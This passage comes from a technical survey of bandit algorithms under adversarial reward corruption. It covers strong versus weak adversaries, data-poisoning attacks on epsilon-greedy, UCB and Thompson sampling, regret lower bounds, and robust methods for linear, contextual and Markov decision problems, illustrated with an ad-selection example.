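For example, suppose Tsallis-INF chooses between the ads with click rates of 0.6 and 0.4, and the adversary sets the reward to 0 whenever the learner shows the better ad. The learner then faces an ordinary stochastic problem with click rates of 0 and 0.4. Tsallis-INF's regret bound for that problem is 235, so it shows the better ad at most 235/0.4 ≈ 588 times on average. The adversary removes about 353 clicks, and the clean regret is about 199,880. With the same budget, a weak adversary can cause a regret of at most about 1,750.

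### The step that fails in the proof

The proof for Tsallis-INF replaces the loss of the arm drawn with an average over the draw. If p_t(i) is the probability of arm i and ℓ_t(i) is its loss after corruption, the step is

E[ℓ_t(I_t)] = E[Σ_i p_t(i) ℓ_t(i)].

Ito points out that this requires the losses to be independent of the draw once the probabilities are fixed. Suppose two arms always have a loss of 0.5, the learner plays each with probability 1/2, and a strong adversary raises the loss of the drawn arm to 1. The left side is then 1, while the right side is 0.75, the average of the two arms' losses of 1 and 0.5.

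*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) restores the independence by describing a strong adversary as one that decides before the draw what it would do to each arm, then carries out the plan for the arm drawn. In the example, the planned loss is 1 for both arms, and both sides of the equation are 1.

Tsallis-INF's corruption bound depends on the largest planned change in each round, but the adversary's budget counts only the change it carries out. In the ad example, the planned changes add up to about 600,000 and the actual ones to 353. The theorem still holds for the planned rewards, but its bound on the clean regret is too loose to be useful.

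### Good learners are cheap to mislead

Jun and colleagues consider an attacker who wants the learner to play a particular inferior arm, the *target*. The attack succeeds if the share of rounds in which the learner plays any other arm tends to zero as the number of rounds grows.

An attacker who knows the true means can lower the rewards of every better arm until its mean is slightly below the target arm's. A learner with logarithmic regret then plays the other arms only about log T times, for fixed gaps. The attacker corrupts rewards only in those rounds, so the total corruption is logarithmic in T. Raising the target's rewards instead would require corruption in nearly every round, because a successful attack makes the learner play the target nearly every time.

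The argument applies to other rates of regret too. Wang and colleagues state it as a general theorem, adapted from earlier work. If a learner's regret is R_T without an attack, some attack with a budget of order R_T causes regret of order T. A learner that wastes few plays on arms that look bad gives the attacker few rewards to falsify. Exp3 explores more than Tsallis-INF, so misleading it takes a larger budget. In the ad example, Exp3's regret bound of 1,665 allows about 4,160 showings of the better ad, so the same attack could need a budget of up to 2,500 units.

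A real attacker would not know the means. Jun and colleagues designed attacks for two learners that do not require them:

- **ε-greedy** plays a random arm with a small probability, typically proportional to 1/t, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average. Whenever it plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a safety margin. The learner then plays the target in every round that is not random.
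- **UCB** requires a similar attack with an additional margin. A larger margin costs more per attack but makes the learner return to the other arms less often. If the attacker knows T, the best margin gives a total cost of order K√(log T), ignoring log log T factors, which is less than logarithmic.

In simulations with two arms, ε-greedy played the target in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB played the target in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. The attacker's first change lowers the better arm's average so much that UCB rarely returns to it. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also gives an attack that changes the rewards by a total of order √(log T), and proves that no attack on UCB can reduce this total by more than log log T factors.

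These attacks rely on rewards without a lower limit. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, an attacker cannot make an arm look terrible with one enormous change, and cannot make a target arm with mean 0 look best by lowering the rewards of the other arms. The attack on the two ads works within these limits because the worse ad's click rate is well above 0.

*Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) extended the logarithmic bound on total corruption to attacks on any learner with logarithmic regret, even if the attacker does not know which algorithm the learner uses. The attacker sees the true rewards and estimates the arms' means from them. Whenever the learner plays an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the reward by a high estimate of how far that arm's mean exceeds the target's. In simulations over 100,000 rounds, this attack worked against ε-greedy,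 UCB and Thompson sampling. It needed slightly more corruption than the specialised attack on ε-greedy and much more than the one on UCB.

Liu and Shroff also studied a learner that updates only after collecting a batch of data, such as a news site that updates overnight. The attacker changes the stored rewards and only needs to make the learner choose the target arm in the next round. With five arms and batches of 1,000 rewards, all 1,000 attacks on each learner succeeded. To measure the size of the changes, they took the square root of the sum of the squared changes and divided it by the same quantity for the original rewards. This ratio was below 10 percent for ε-greedy, below 2 percent for UCB and below 5 percent for Thompson sampling.

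### Why the factor K is unavoidable

Later algorithms removed the factor K from BARBAR's corruption term for weak adversaries, but Wang and colleagues prove that every learner must have regret of order KC against a strong adversary. Their proof uses one arm that always gives a reward of ε and K − 1 arms that always give 0. Whenever the learner plays the good arm, the adversary changes its reward to 0. With a budget of C, the adversary can hide the good arm this way for C/ε plays.

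With ten arms, ε = 0.1 and C = 100, the adversary can hide the good arm for 1,000 plays. After 5,000 rounds, at least five arms have had no more than 1,000 plays each, and the good arm may be one of them. If it is, the learner has played worthless arms for at least 4,000 rounds and lost at least 400 units, four times the budget. A weak adversary would have to lower the good arm's reward in every round, whether or not the learner played it. Its budget would run out after 1,000 rounds, and the learner can lose at most 100 units in that time.

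A learner that knows C can match this lower bound. Elimination with wider confidence intervals, the method of Lykouris and colleagues for a known budget, needs no change. Its analysis only requires that false rewards change an arm's observed total by at most C, which is true whenever the adversary acts. Wang and colleagues show that its regret is at most of order

Σ_i log T/Δ_i + KC.

The earlier figure of about 1,560 for the two ads with C = 300 therefore also holds against a strong adversary. Wang and colleagues also give a version that stops eliminating arms once the remaining gaps are small. Its regret is of order √(KT log T) + KC, regardless of the gaps.

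### When the rewards are adversarial as well

A strong adversary can also corrupt observations when the true rewards follow no fixed distribution. In *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues (2020) give the example of a sender routing data through a network whose delays change unpredictably, while an attacker detects which path the sender has chosen and floods it with dummy packets.

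They first show that an ordinary adversarial algorithm does not protect against these attackers. If a learner has regret of order √T on every two-armed problem, then for any ε between 0 and 1/8, an attacker with a budget of order T^(1/2+2ε) can cause regret of order T^(1−ε) with high probability. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves a related result, that an attacker can make any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T play a target arm in almost every round, using total corruption that also grows more slowly than T.

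Importance weighting makes Exp3 especially vulnerable. If the learner plays an arm that had a 0.01 probability of being chosen, and the adversary removes one unit of its reward, the arm's estimated total falls by 100. A weak adversary gains nothing on average from this, because the learner sees only one in a hundred of its changes, but a strong adversary can wait until the learner chooses the arm before corrupting its reward.

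Yang and colleagues' algorithm, ExpRb, adds a correction to rewards from arms that have become rare. Let q be the lowest probability recorded for an arm so far, starting at 1. If the learner plays the arm with a smaller probability p, it adds

C(1 − p/q)

to the observed reward, up to a maximum of 1. Dividing by p, as importance weighting requires, raises the arm's estimated total by C(1/p − 1/q). For example, with C = 10 and a fall from 0.1 to 0.098, the learner adds 0.2 to the reward and about 2.04 to the estimate.

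The intermediate terms cancel in the sum of these increases, so the total is C(1/p_min − 1) if the lowest recorded probability is p_min and the cap of 1 never applies. An attacker with budget C can lower the estimate by at most C/p_min, so the correction offsets nearly all of the possible reduction. If the cap applies, the algorithm lowers q only part of the way and makes the rest of the correction in later plays.

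The correction also makes bad arms look better than they are, but the total added to the observed rewards is much smaller than the total added to the estimates. It is at most C log(1/p_min) per arm, because 1 − p/q is never more than log(q/p). ExpRb reserves a little exploration for every arm, which keeps log(1/p_min) at order log T. Its regret is therefore of order

√(KT log K) + KC log T.

Yang and colleagues measure regret by comparing the best arm's clean rewards with the corrupted rewards the learner receives. Using the learner's clean rewards instead changes the regret by at most C. The KC lower bound also applies here because fixed rewards are a special case of adversarial ones, so the corruption term is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. But ExpRb needs an upper bound on C to calculate the correction.

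### What it costs not to know C

Tsallis-INF does not need to know C against a weak adversary, but against a strong one, a learner that does not know C cannot have both logarithmic regret without an attack and a useful guarantee under attack. Suppose its regret were at most of order log T + C^β for some fixed power β. Then an attack with a budget of order log T would cause regret of at most a power of log T. But by the theorem on how much corruption an attack needs, some attack with a budget of that order causes regret of order T.

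The same reasoning gives a trade-off for larger regrets. If a learner guarantees regret of T^α + C^β, an attack with a budget of order T^α can cause regret of order T. The guarantee can therefore hold only if β is at least 1/α. For example, a learner with regret of order √T without an attack has a corruption term of at least order C².

Wang and colleagues achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, with PE-WR, an algorithm for random rewards. It eliminates arms in phases that double in length, and widens the confidence intervals to allow for an assumed amount of corruption. This amount starts at no more than √T/K and eventually halves with each phase. As long as the assumed amount exceeds C, the learner keeps the best arm with high probability.

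Once the assumed amount falls below C, the adversary can make the learner discard the best arm. Let L be the length of the first phase in which this can happen. Each remaining arm gets at least L/K plays in that phase, so an adversary with budget C can hide a difference in means of at most about 2CK/L. Only about log₂ C phases remain, so the rest of the run lasts at most order CL rounds. Multiplying the loss per round by the number of rounds gives regret of order KC². The full bound is √(KT) + KC², up to logarithmic factors.

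The table compares bounds for ten arms, nine of them with a gap of 0.1, over a million rounds. It drops all constants, as well as the logarithms in PE-WR's bound.

| C | Weak adversary, C unknown (Tsallis-INF) | Strong adversary, C known (wider intervals) | Strong adversary, C unknown (PE-WR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,240 | 1,240 | 3,160 |
| 10 | 1,250 | 1,340 | 4,160 |
| 100 | 1,340 | 2,240 | above 100,000 |
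| 1,000 | 2,240 | 11,240 | above 100,000 |

A learner can tolerate more corruption if it accepts more regret when there is no attack. Wang and colleagues run copies of an elimination algorithm with assumed corruption budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and use a second bandit algorithm to choose among them. One version has pseudo-regret of order √(KC) T^(2/3), up to logarithms. For a fixed number of arms, this guarantee remains useful for budgets up to nearly T^(2/3), while PE-WR's stops being useful near √T. But a million rounds are too few to benefit, since with ten arms the bound is already 31,600 for C = 1 and 100,000 for C = 10.

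Yang and colleagues left open whether a learner facing adversarial rewards must know the corruption budget C to keep its regret sublinear in T. For random rewards, PE-WR achieves sublinear regret without knowing C, provided that C is well below √(T/K).

### Charging for the chosen arm or the worst arm

Both adversaries can be compared within one model by considering the corruptions they plan. The strong budget C counts only the changes the adversary carries out, while the weak budget C_∞ counts the largest change it plans in each round. The strong budget is never larger than the weak one, so a limit of the same size allows more damage when it applies to the strong budget.

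Liu and colleagues use both measures for linear bandits, the problems with d known numbers per arm and unknown weights that Zhao and Tan also study. If the weights stay fixed, the best possible regret, up to logarithms, is of order

d√T + dC for the strong budget, and d√T + √d C_∞ for the weak one.

Which bound is smaller depends on how selectively the adversary acts. If it always changes the arm played as much as any other, the two budgets are equal and the weak bound is smaller by a factor of √d. If it plans large changes to arms that the learner rarely plays, C_∞ can be far larger than C, as in the attack on Tsallis-INF.

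Liu and colleagues reach both rates with the same elimination method, which takes either dC or √d C_∞ as an input to set its threshold for discarding arms. In each round, the method draws an arm at random from a distribution that stays fixed for the epoch. Some earlier elimination methods fixed only the number of times each arm was played and left the order open. Liu and colleagues also prove that a deterministic learner must have regret of order d√T + dC_∞ in the worst case. The adversary can predict the learner's next arm and corrupt only that arm, which makes C_∞ equal to C.

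### Linear bandits with adversarial weights

For the problem where the weights may also change in every round, Liu and colleagues proved bounds of order d√T + √d C_∞ for the weak budget and √(d³T) + dC for the strong one. The first term of the strong bound is larger by a factor of √d, and they asked whether this was necessary. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, October 2026) showed that the extra factor is unnecessary.

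In their model, an adversary chooses the weights in each round from what happened earlier. The learner draws one of K arms, and the adversary then sees the arm and its noisy reward before changing the observation. True rewards lie between −1 and 1, the noise is bounded and averages zero, and the learner knows the arms, T and C. With high probability, regret on the true rewards is at most of order

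√(dT log K) + dC,

up to logarithms. The first term matches the best known rate without corruption, and the second matches a lower bound of order dC. With 10,000 ads described by 20 numbers each and a million visitors, the first term is about 13,600, compared with 89,400 for √(d³T). The corruption term is 20C, whereas ExpRb, which ignores the descriptions, has at least 10,000C.

Since the true rewards are already adversarial, it may seem that the learner could treat the corruption as one more change to the weights. Di and Gu give two reasons why it cannot:

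- **The changes need not be linear.** The adversary can falsify one ad and leave similar ads alone. No single set of weights chosen before the draw may fit the observations it would produce for all the ads.
- **Regret counts the true rewards.** A learner could do well on the falsified rewards and still choose badly. In an ordinary bandit, where the arms share no structure, a separate planned reward for each arm could represent the corruption, but this second objection would remain.

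The CRW-FTRL algorithm replaces ordinary importance weighting with an estimate that limits the effect of each corrupted reward. It gives every arm i a *radius* r_i that never decreases. Whichever arm the learner draws, one unit of corruption changes the estimated reward of arm i by at most 3r_i. The total error for arm i is therefore at most 3C times its final radius.

The regularizer includes a bonus proportional to r_i, large enough to offset this error. Like the correction in ExpRb, the bonus favours arms whose estimates an attacker could have lowered the most. The algorithm chooses the radii and the probabilities together, which limits the regret from the growing bonuses to order dC, up to logarithms.

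The bound depends on K only through log K, so Di and Gu extend it to infinitely many arms with a fine grid. This gives regret of order d√T + dC, the same rate as for fixed weights. However, the number of grid points grows exponentially with d, and Di and Gu leave open whether an efficient algorithm can reach this rate.

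## Linear, contextual and many-step problems

A site with 10,000 ads and a million visitors can show each ad only 100 times on average. If it learns about each ad separately, the adversarial rate √(KT) is 100,000, which is too large to be very useful. With the linear bandits of the previous section, the site can use its experience with some ads to judge others. In a more realistic model, the list of suitable ads can also differ from visitor to visitor, and what the site shows now can affect what the visitor does next.

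### What one arm reveals about another

In a linear bandit, a known list x of d numbers describes each arm. The arm's expected reward is

x·θ = x_1 θ_1 + … + x_d θ_d,

where the weights θ are unknown. Suppose the first number indicates whether an ad offers a discount and the second whether it contains a video. A site that has often shown a discount ad (1, 0) and a video ad (0, 1) can predict the click rate of an ad with both features, (1, 1), without ever showing it. This is why the adversarial rate from the previous section, √(dT log K), depends mainly on d and only slightly on the number of arms.

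With fixed weights and finitely many arms, regret can be logarithmic. A natural guess for the rate is d log T/Δ, but the true rate can be much smaller. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, found the exact constant in front of log T, which Zhao and Tan call the *information-acquisition complexity* c*. Let the learner play each arm x about n(x) log T times. The matrix V(n) = Σ n(x) x xᵀ records how much data this gives in each direction. Then c* is the minimum of

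Σ n(x) Δ_x, subject to xᵀ V(n)⁻¹ x ≤ Δ_x²/2 for every worse arm x.

The left side of the constraint is, up to the factor log T, the variance of the estimated reward of arm x when the noise has variance 1. So c* log T is the least regret the learner can incur while gathering enough data to rule out every worse arm. Plays of the best arm add data without adding regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that c* log T is a lower bound in the long run for any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T on every problem, and they give an algorithm that attains it. If the arms share no structure, c* is the sum of 2/Δ_i, which matches the Lai–Robbins bound for this kind of noise.

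One of Lattimore and Szepesvári's examples shows how far c* can fall below 1/Δ. Take three arms, with θ = (1, 0):

- Arm 1 is (1, 0), with an expected reward of 1.
- Arm 2 is (0, 1), with an expected reward of 0.
- Arm 3 is (0.99, 0.02), with an expected reward of 0.99.

The smallest gap, Δ, is 0.01. A learner that compares arms 1 and 3 directly needs about 2 log T/0.01² plays of arm 3, which gives a regret of 200 log T. But arm 3 can be better than arm 1 only if θ_2 exceeds 0.5. The learner can measure θ_2 by playing arm 2, and 2 log T/0.5² = 8 log T plays are enough to rule out a value above 0.5. Each play adds 1 to the regret, so c* is 8, while 1/Δ is 100.

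UCB and Thompson sampling do not use this shortcut. Once they have identified arm 2 as bad, they almost stop playing it, although it is the most informative arm. Lattimore and Szepesvári show that methods of either type can be arbitrarily far from the best rate, so a learner must sometimes play an arm already identified as bad to reach c*.

### Test, switch and switch back

The first bound for linear bandits with corruption, which Li and co-authors proved in 2019, was of order d⁶ log² T/Δ² + d^2.5 C log T/Δ. With 20 numbers per ad, d^2.5 is already about 1,800. Lee, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Near Instance-Optimality and Minimax-Optimality in Stochastic and Adversarial Linear Bandits Simultaneously*, reduced it to order c* log² T + C for large T, without telling the learner C. (Their adversary is slightly weaker, since its changes must themselves be linear in the arm's description.)

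Their algorithm works in blocks that double in length. Before each block, it solves a version of the minimization problem for c*, using gaps estimated in the previous block, and turns the solution into probabilities for choosing each arm. Earlier algorithms that aimed for c* chose their arms deterministically, so an adversary could predict which observations to falsify. Choosing arms at random prevents this, but it makes some importance-weighted estimates very large, so the algorithm replaces the plain average with one that limits the effect of extreme values.

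A second algorithm adds protection against fully adversarial rewards. It alternates between two phases:

1. **Adversarial phase.** The learner runs an adversarial linear bandit algorithm for some minimum time. It then waits until one arm stands out, which means that the learner has clearly outperformed every other arm but not this one.
2. **Stochastic phase.** The learner plays the leading arm at least half the time and otherwise uses the probabilities derived from c*. It keeps checking that every other arm's estimated gap stays between 0.39 and 1.81 times its value at the end of phase 1, and that the learner has not fallen far behind the leader.

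If a check fails, the learner returns to phase 1, which must now last at least twice as long as the previous phase 1. SAO and SAPO, by contrast, never switch back.

The doubling limits the regret an adversary can cause with false alarms. Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the second phase never ends once the minimum time exceeds order C²/d, ignoring logarithms. An adversarial phase of length L adds regret of order √(dL), which is of order C when L is C²/d. Total regret on clean rewards is of order d log² T/Δ + C, and without corruption the first term improves to c* log² T for large T. In the adversarial setting, regret is of order √(dT), up to logarithms.

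All these bounds hold with high probability. Lee and colleagues extend Auer and Chiang's impossibility proof to show that no algorithm can avoid the second logarithm if its adversarial regret is also sublinear with high probability.

However, the c* guarantee takes effect only at very large T, because the full bound also contains a term of order d (log T)^1.5/Δ from the first phase. In the three-arm example, ignoring constants, this term is larger until log T exceeds 625, which means T is about 10²⁷¹.

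### A reduction that works for many problems

The self-bounding argument for Tsallis-INF needs a regret bound that shrinks when the learner concentrates on the best arm. Nobody had proved such a bound for the linear bandit algorithms with the best dependence on d. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (Dann, Wei and Zimmert, 2023) gives a two-step method for turning an ordinary adversarial algorithm into one with such a bound.

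The first step assumes an algorithm that accepts a *candidate* arm as input. Its regret against the candidate after t rounds is at most of order √(c log T × N), where N is the expected number of plays of other arms and c depends on the problem. Against any other arm it only has the worst-case bound √(ct). An outer procedure searches for the right candidate:

1. Choose a candidate at random and run the algorithm.
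2. Count how often the algorithm plays each arm.
3. If another arm has taken at least half of the rounds in this epoch, and the epoch is at least twice as long as the previous one, make that arm the candidate and restart.

With random rewards, the best arm becomes the candidate because even an algorithm with the wrong candidate eventually plays it most of the time. Each play of a worse arm adds at least Δ to the regret, so a regret of √(ct) allows at most √(ct)/Δ such plays on average. This is less than half of the t rounds once t exceeds 4c/Δ², and the best arm can then be identified from the play counts. Finding it adds regret of order c/Δ, without a factor of log T. In the adversarial regime, the epochs grow quickly enough that their regrets still sum to order √(cT).

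The second step builds the algorithm around a candidate arm. In each round, a rule similar to Tsallis-INF chooses whether to play the candidate or let an ordinary adversarial algorithm choose among the other arms. The ordinary algorithm learns only in the rounds when it chooses the arm. If it gets each round with probability 0.01, its regret bound is about ten times what it would be with full data, which makes the algorithm look worse than it could be.

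Dann and colleagues therefore require the ordinary algorithm's regret to be at most of order √(c Σ_t 1/q_t), plus a smaller term, where q_t is the probability that the algorithm is used in round t. The top-level rule subtracts this amount from the second option's estimated loss as a bonus. If the best arm is among the others, the bonus makes up for the slow learning. If the candidate is best, the bonus leads to some unnecessary plays of other arms, but these add regret of only order √(c log T × Σ_t q_t). Since Σ_t q_t is the expected number of rounds given to the other arms, this bound has the form required for the first step.

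Standard algorithms with suitable learning rates meet the requirement. For linear bandits the result is pseudo-regret of order √(dT log K) against an adversary and

d log K log T/Δ + √(C d log K log T/Δ)

in the corrupted stochastic regime. This has one logarithm of T fewer than the bound of Lee and colleagues, which Auer and Chiang's theorem permits because the guarantee is for pseudo-regret. The same construction covers graph feedback, including graphs in which some arms do not reveal their own losses. Exploration is then so costly that the adversarial rate is T^(2/3), and the corruption term grows with C^(2/3) instead of √C.

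The drawback of this generality is that the bound depends on d/Δ, which is 200 in the three-arm example, compared with a c* of 8.

### IA-FTRL: reaching c* without tests

Lee and colleagues asked whether a simple FTRL algorithm could do as well as their tests. Zhao and Tan later gave one whose main term depends on c*. It is called IA-FTRL, for information-acquisition FTRL, and each round has three steps:

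1. The learner computes probabilities q by exponential weights from the estimated total losses, as in Exp3.
2. It estimates every arm's gap from the same totals.
3. It mixes q with a small amount of exploration, which it chooses to minimize the estimated regret subject to limits on the errors of its loss estimates.

The limits in the third step depend on the estimated gaps, so an arm far behind the leader can have much larger estimation errors than one close to it. Earlier FTRL methods kept the errors uniformly small by exploring all directions in every round, which tied their regret to 1/Δ.

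The learner does not know the ideal numbers of plays n(x) in the definition of c*, but the proof can use them for comparison. With random rewards, the gap estimates are eventually accurate enough that a mixture of q and exploration in proportion to n(x)/t satisfies all the limits in round t. This exploration adds about c*/t to the regret. Because the learner minimizes the estimated regret, it does at least as well up to a constant factor, and its total over T rounds is of order c* log T. Against an adversary, exploration in all directions also satisfies the limits, which preserves the usual regret bound of √(dT log K).

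The table compares the three approaches. K is the number of arms, and the bounds omit constants and terms that do not grow with T or C.

| Algorithm | Random rewards | Adversarial rewards | Additional term for corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | c* log T log(KT) + d (log KT)^1.5/Δ | √(dT log T log(KT)) | C, on clean rewards |
| Dann and colleagues | d log K log T/Δ | √(dT log K) | √(C d log K log T/Δ), on corrupted rewards |
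| Zhao and Tan | c* log K log T | √(dT log K) | √(C d log K) × Δ^(−129/256), on corrupted rewards |

With corruption, the first term in Lee and colleagues' bound becomes d log T log(KT)/Δ. In the stochastic regime, all three results hold only if there is a single best arm.

In IA-FTRL's regret bound, the terms that do not grow with T are enormous. With three arms and two numbers per arm, one of them exceeds 20 trillion in the proof. The theorem shows how regret grows with T, but for a run of realistic length only the adversarial bound is informative.

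Zhao and Tan use a three-armed example to show that the corruption term cannot be of order √(c*C), even though the main term now depends on c*. The arms are (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1). The first two have expected losses of Δ/2 and −Δ/2, but the learner does not know which arm has which loss. The third has an expected loss of 1/2. Playing either of the first two arms reveals the losses of both, so the learner can compare them while playing the better one. Only ruling out the third arm adds regret, and c* is 4/(1 + Δ), which approaches 4 as the gap Δ shrinks.

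The adversary, however, only has to hide a difference of Δ. As in Ito's lower bound, it shrinks the gap until the learner cannot detect it before the budget runs out. Here a budget of C lasts for about n = 2C/Δ rounds, and the learner's regret on the corrupted losses is at least √n/16. For large enough C and T, every algorithm therefore has regret of at least

(1/16) × min(√T, √(C/Δ))

on one of the two orderings. For small gaps this exceeds any fixed multiple of √(c*C). Thus c* measures how cheaply the learner can gather information, while the damage from corruption also depends on how cheaply the adversary can hide the best arm.

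Zhao and Tan also consider infinitely many arms, where gaps can be arbitrarily small. A similar algorithm works if the instance is *sharp*, meaning that an arm's gap is at least proportional to its distance from the best arm. This condition holds when the best arm is a corner of a polygon, but fails on a circle, where an arm at a small distance s from the best one has a gap of only about s²/2. For one problem that is not sharp, they prove that regret must reach order C^(2/3) when C is about √T, so no algorithm can guarantee a corruption term of order √C on all such problems.

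### When the available arms change every round

In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees some information before each choice. A site may know a visitor's location and past purchases, and can describe each ad by numbers that combine features of the ad and the visitor. The weights θ stay fixed, but the list of arms changes every round. Regret now compares the learner with the best ad for each visitor, not with one ad for everybody.

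In linear contextual bandits, the same arm may never appear twice, so an algorithm cannot rely on eliminating bad arms. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) gives this as the reason why most earlier robust methods do not carry over. Robust methods are still needed, because an attacker can make an ordinary linear contextual algorithm choose a target arm in almost every round with total corruption that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

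The standard method, OFUL, is a linear version of UCB. It estimates θ by least squares from all past rewards. An arm x then has an *uncertainty* of

u(x) = √(xᵀ V⁻¹ x),

where V is the sum of x xᵀ over the arms played so far, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is large if the learner has little data about arms that resemble x. OFUL plays the arm with the highest estimated reward plus β u(x), where β is large enough to cover the error in the estimate.

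For random noise, β can be of order √d. The uncertainties of the arms played add up to at most order √(dT), so regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithms. With a corruption of C, the simplest remedy is to increase β by order C, but this adds C√(dT) to the regret. For d = 20, C = 300 and a million visitors, the added term is 1.3 million, which is more than the site could lose.

Increasing β by C is necessary only because a false reward can have great influence when it comes from an unfamiliar arm. A false click on an ad unlike any other may determine the estimate for that whole type of ad, while one on a familiar type hardly matters among thousands of genuine observations. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore give less weight to observations from uncertain arms. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, multiplies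 each observation in the regression by

w = min(1, α/u(x)), with α of order √d/C.

For d = 20 and C = 300, α is about 0.015. An observation from an arm with uncertainty 0.5 gets a weight of 0.03, and one from an arm with uncertainty 0.01 gets full weight. The learner limits the influence that any reward could have if it were false, without trying to identify which rewards are false.

The bound follows in three steps, again ignoring logarithms:

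- A false change of size c contributes at most w u(x) c ≤ αc to the error that β must cover. All the corruption together contributes at most αC, which is of order √d, so β keeps the order it has without corruption.
- In rounds with full weight, the uncertainties still add up to at most √(dT). These rounds contribute β√(dT), or order d√T.
- In the other rounds, u(x) equals w u(x)²/α. The sum of w u(x)² over all rounds is of order d, because every observation reduces the uncertainty of similar arms. These rounds contribute βd/α, or order dC.

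The total regret is of order d√T + dC. For the same site, this is 20,000 + 6,000 before constants and logarithms. The adversary in this model is strong, and both terms match known lower bounds. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues obtained the same rate for a fixed set of arms, so letting the arms change does not make corruption more harmful in the worst case.

The bound also covers a slightly wrong linear model. If the true click rates differ from the model's by up to 0.001, the errors over a million visitors amount to a corruption of up to 1,000 units, even without an adversary.

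### When the learner does not know C

The weights of CW-OFUL depend on C. A learner that does not know C can set α as if C were √T, which increases the regret bound only by a constant factor. The regret is then of order d√T for any corruption up to √T, or 1,000 units for a million visitors, but there is no guarantee beyond that. He et al. prove that every algorithm with near-optimal regret on clean data has this limitation. As with ordinary bandits facing a strong adversary, a small amount of corruption can mislead a learner that has low regret without an attack. A linear model with an error of 0.001 per visitor would already reach the 1,000-unit limit.

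Against a weak adversary, the learner can do better. In 2022, Wei, Dann and Zimmert gave an algorithm that does not require C as an input and has regret of order d^4.5 √T + d⁴C, where C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any available arm. The algorithm is computationally inefficient, and d⁴ is 160,000 when 20 numbers describe each ad. A practical version has regret of order d√T + √(T Σ c_t²), where c_t is the size of the change in round t. For 300 changes of one unit in a million rounds, the second term is about 17,300, compared with 6,000 for CW-OFUL with a known C.

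Another approach works when the lists of arms come from a fixed distribution. The learner can then choose among rules instead of arms. Each weight vector defines a rule, which plays the available arm that looks best under those weights. The average description of the arms a rule plays is fixed, so it can serve as an arm in an ordinary linear bandit. Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli (2026), in *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits*, extend this to lists that depend on earlier lists, as when a visitor's interests drift. The learner delays passing each reward to the linear bandit algorithm, so that the current list is almost independent of the data used to make the current choice. They note that methods for corrupted linear bandits can then serve as the underlying algorithm, which would make elimination possible again.

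A best-of-both-worlds guarantee is also possible in a contextual problem without a linear model. When the learner is compared with the best of M fixed rules for choosing among K arms, the reduction of Dann and colleagues gives regret of order √(KT log M) against an adversary and K log M log T/Δ with random rewards, where Δ is now the gap between the best and second-best rule.

### Corruption together with extreme noise

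CW-OFUL also assumes that extreme random errors are very rare. But purchases or trading profits can be *heavy-tailed*, with occasional values so large that the variance is infinite. Genuine and corrupted extreme values look alike, so a learner needs protection from both. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (Tani and Futami, 2026) assumes only that the average of |noise|^(1+ε) is finite for some ε in (0, 1], where ε = 1 corresponds to finite variance.

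Their algorithm replaces the squared error in the regression with the *Huber loss*, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so no single reward can pull the estimate very far. It also divides each error by a scale that increases with the arm's uncertainty and with C. This reduces the weight of uncertain arms in nearly the same way as CW-OFUL. If C is known, the regret is of order

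d T^(1/(1+ε)) + d T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))) × C.

For ε = 1 this is d√T + dC, as before. Over a million rounds, lowering ε to 1/2 raises the first term from 1,000d to 10,000d and makes each unit of corruption ten times as damaging. Because the learner must tolerate larger random errors in genuine rewards, false rewards can mislead it more.

Tani and Futami's update takes the same time in every round, while an earlier method for corruption and heavy tails had to reprocess all past data each time and required finite variance. Tani and Futami also give versions that don't require C or the size of the noise as inputs and still have sublinear regret guarantees.

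### Markov decision processes with false rewards

In all the problems so far, the learner's choice affects its reward but not the situation it faces next. In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), it can affect both. The learner goes through T episodes of H steps each. In every step it observes one of S states, takes one of A actions, receives a reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For a website, an episode might be a visit of five pages, the state might describe what the visitor is looking for, and the action might be the page the site suggests next.

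A *policy* specifies what to do in each state at each step, and regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy. If an adversary can change the rewards but not the transition probabilities, each policy has a fixed probability of visiting each state and taking each action there. Its expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities. The problem therefore resembles a linear bandit in which the visit probabilities describe each policy, which is why FTRL and the self-bounding argument carry over.

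The learner usually has to estimate the transition probabilities as well. Jin, Huang and Luo gave a best-of-both-worlds algorithm for this case in 2021. Dann and colleagues report that its regret is of order HS√(AT) log T for adversarial rewards and H⁶S²A log² T/Δ′ for random ones, where Δ′ is the smallest gap between actions within a state. Their own reduction lowers H⁶ to H², but its bound has an extra logarithm and depends on the gap between whole policies, which can be smaller than Δ′.

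*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) proves a bound for corrupted rewards that has the same form as the one for Tsallis-INF. Apart from a term of order log² T without a gap, the regret is of order

U + √(UC), with U = H²S⁴A log² T/Δ.

Corruption therefore adds only order √C on the corrupted rewards, even though the learner does not know the transitions.

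These logarithmic bounds are useful only over very long runs. For ten states, three actions, five steps, a gap of 0.1 and a million episodes, all three exceed 100 million with constants dropped, while the site can lose at most five million. The adversarial bound of Jin, Huang and Luo is about 1.2 million, so it is already useful at this length.

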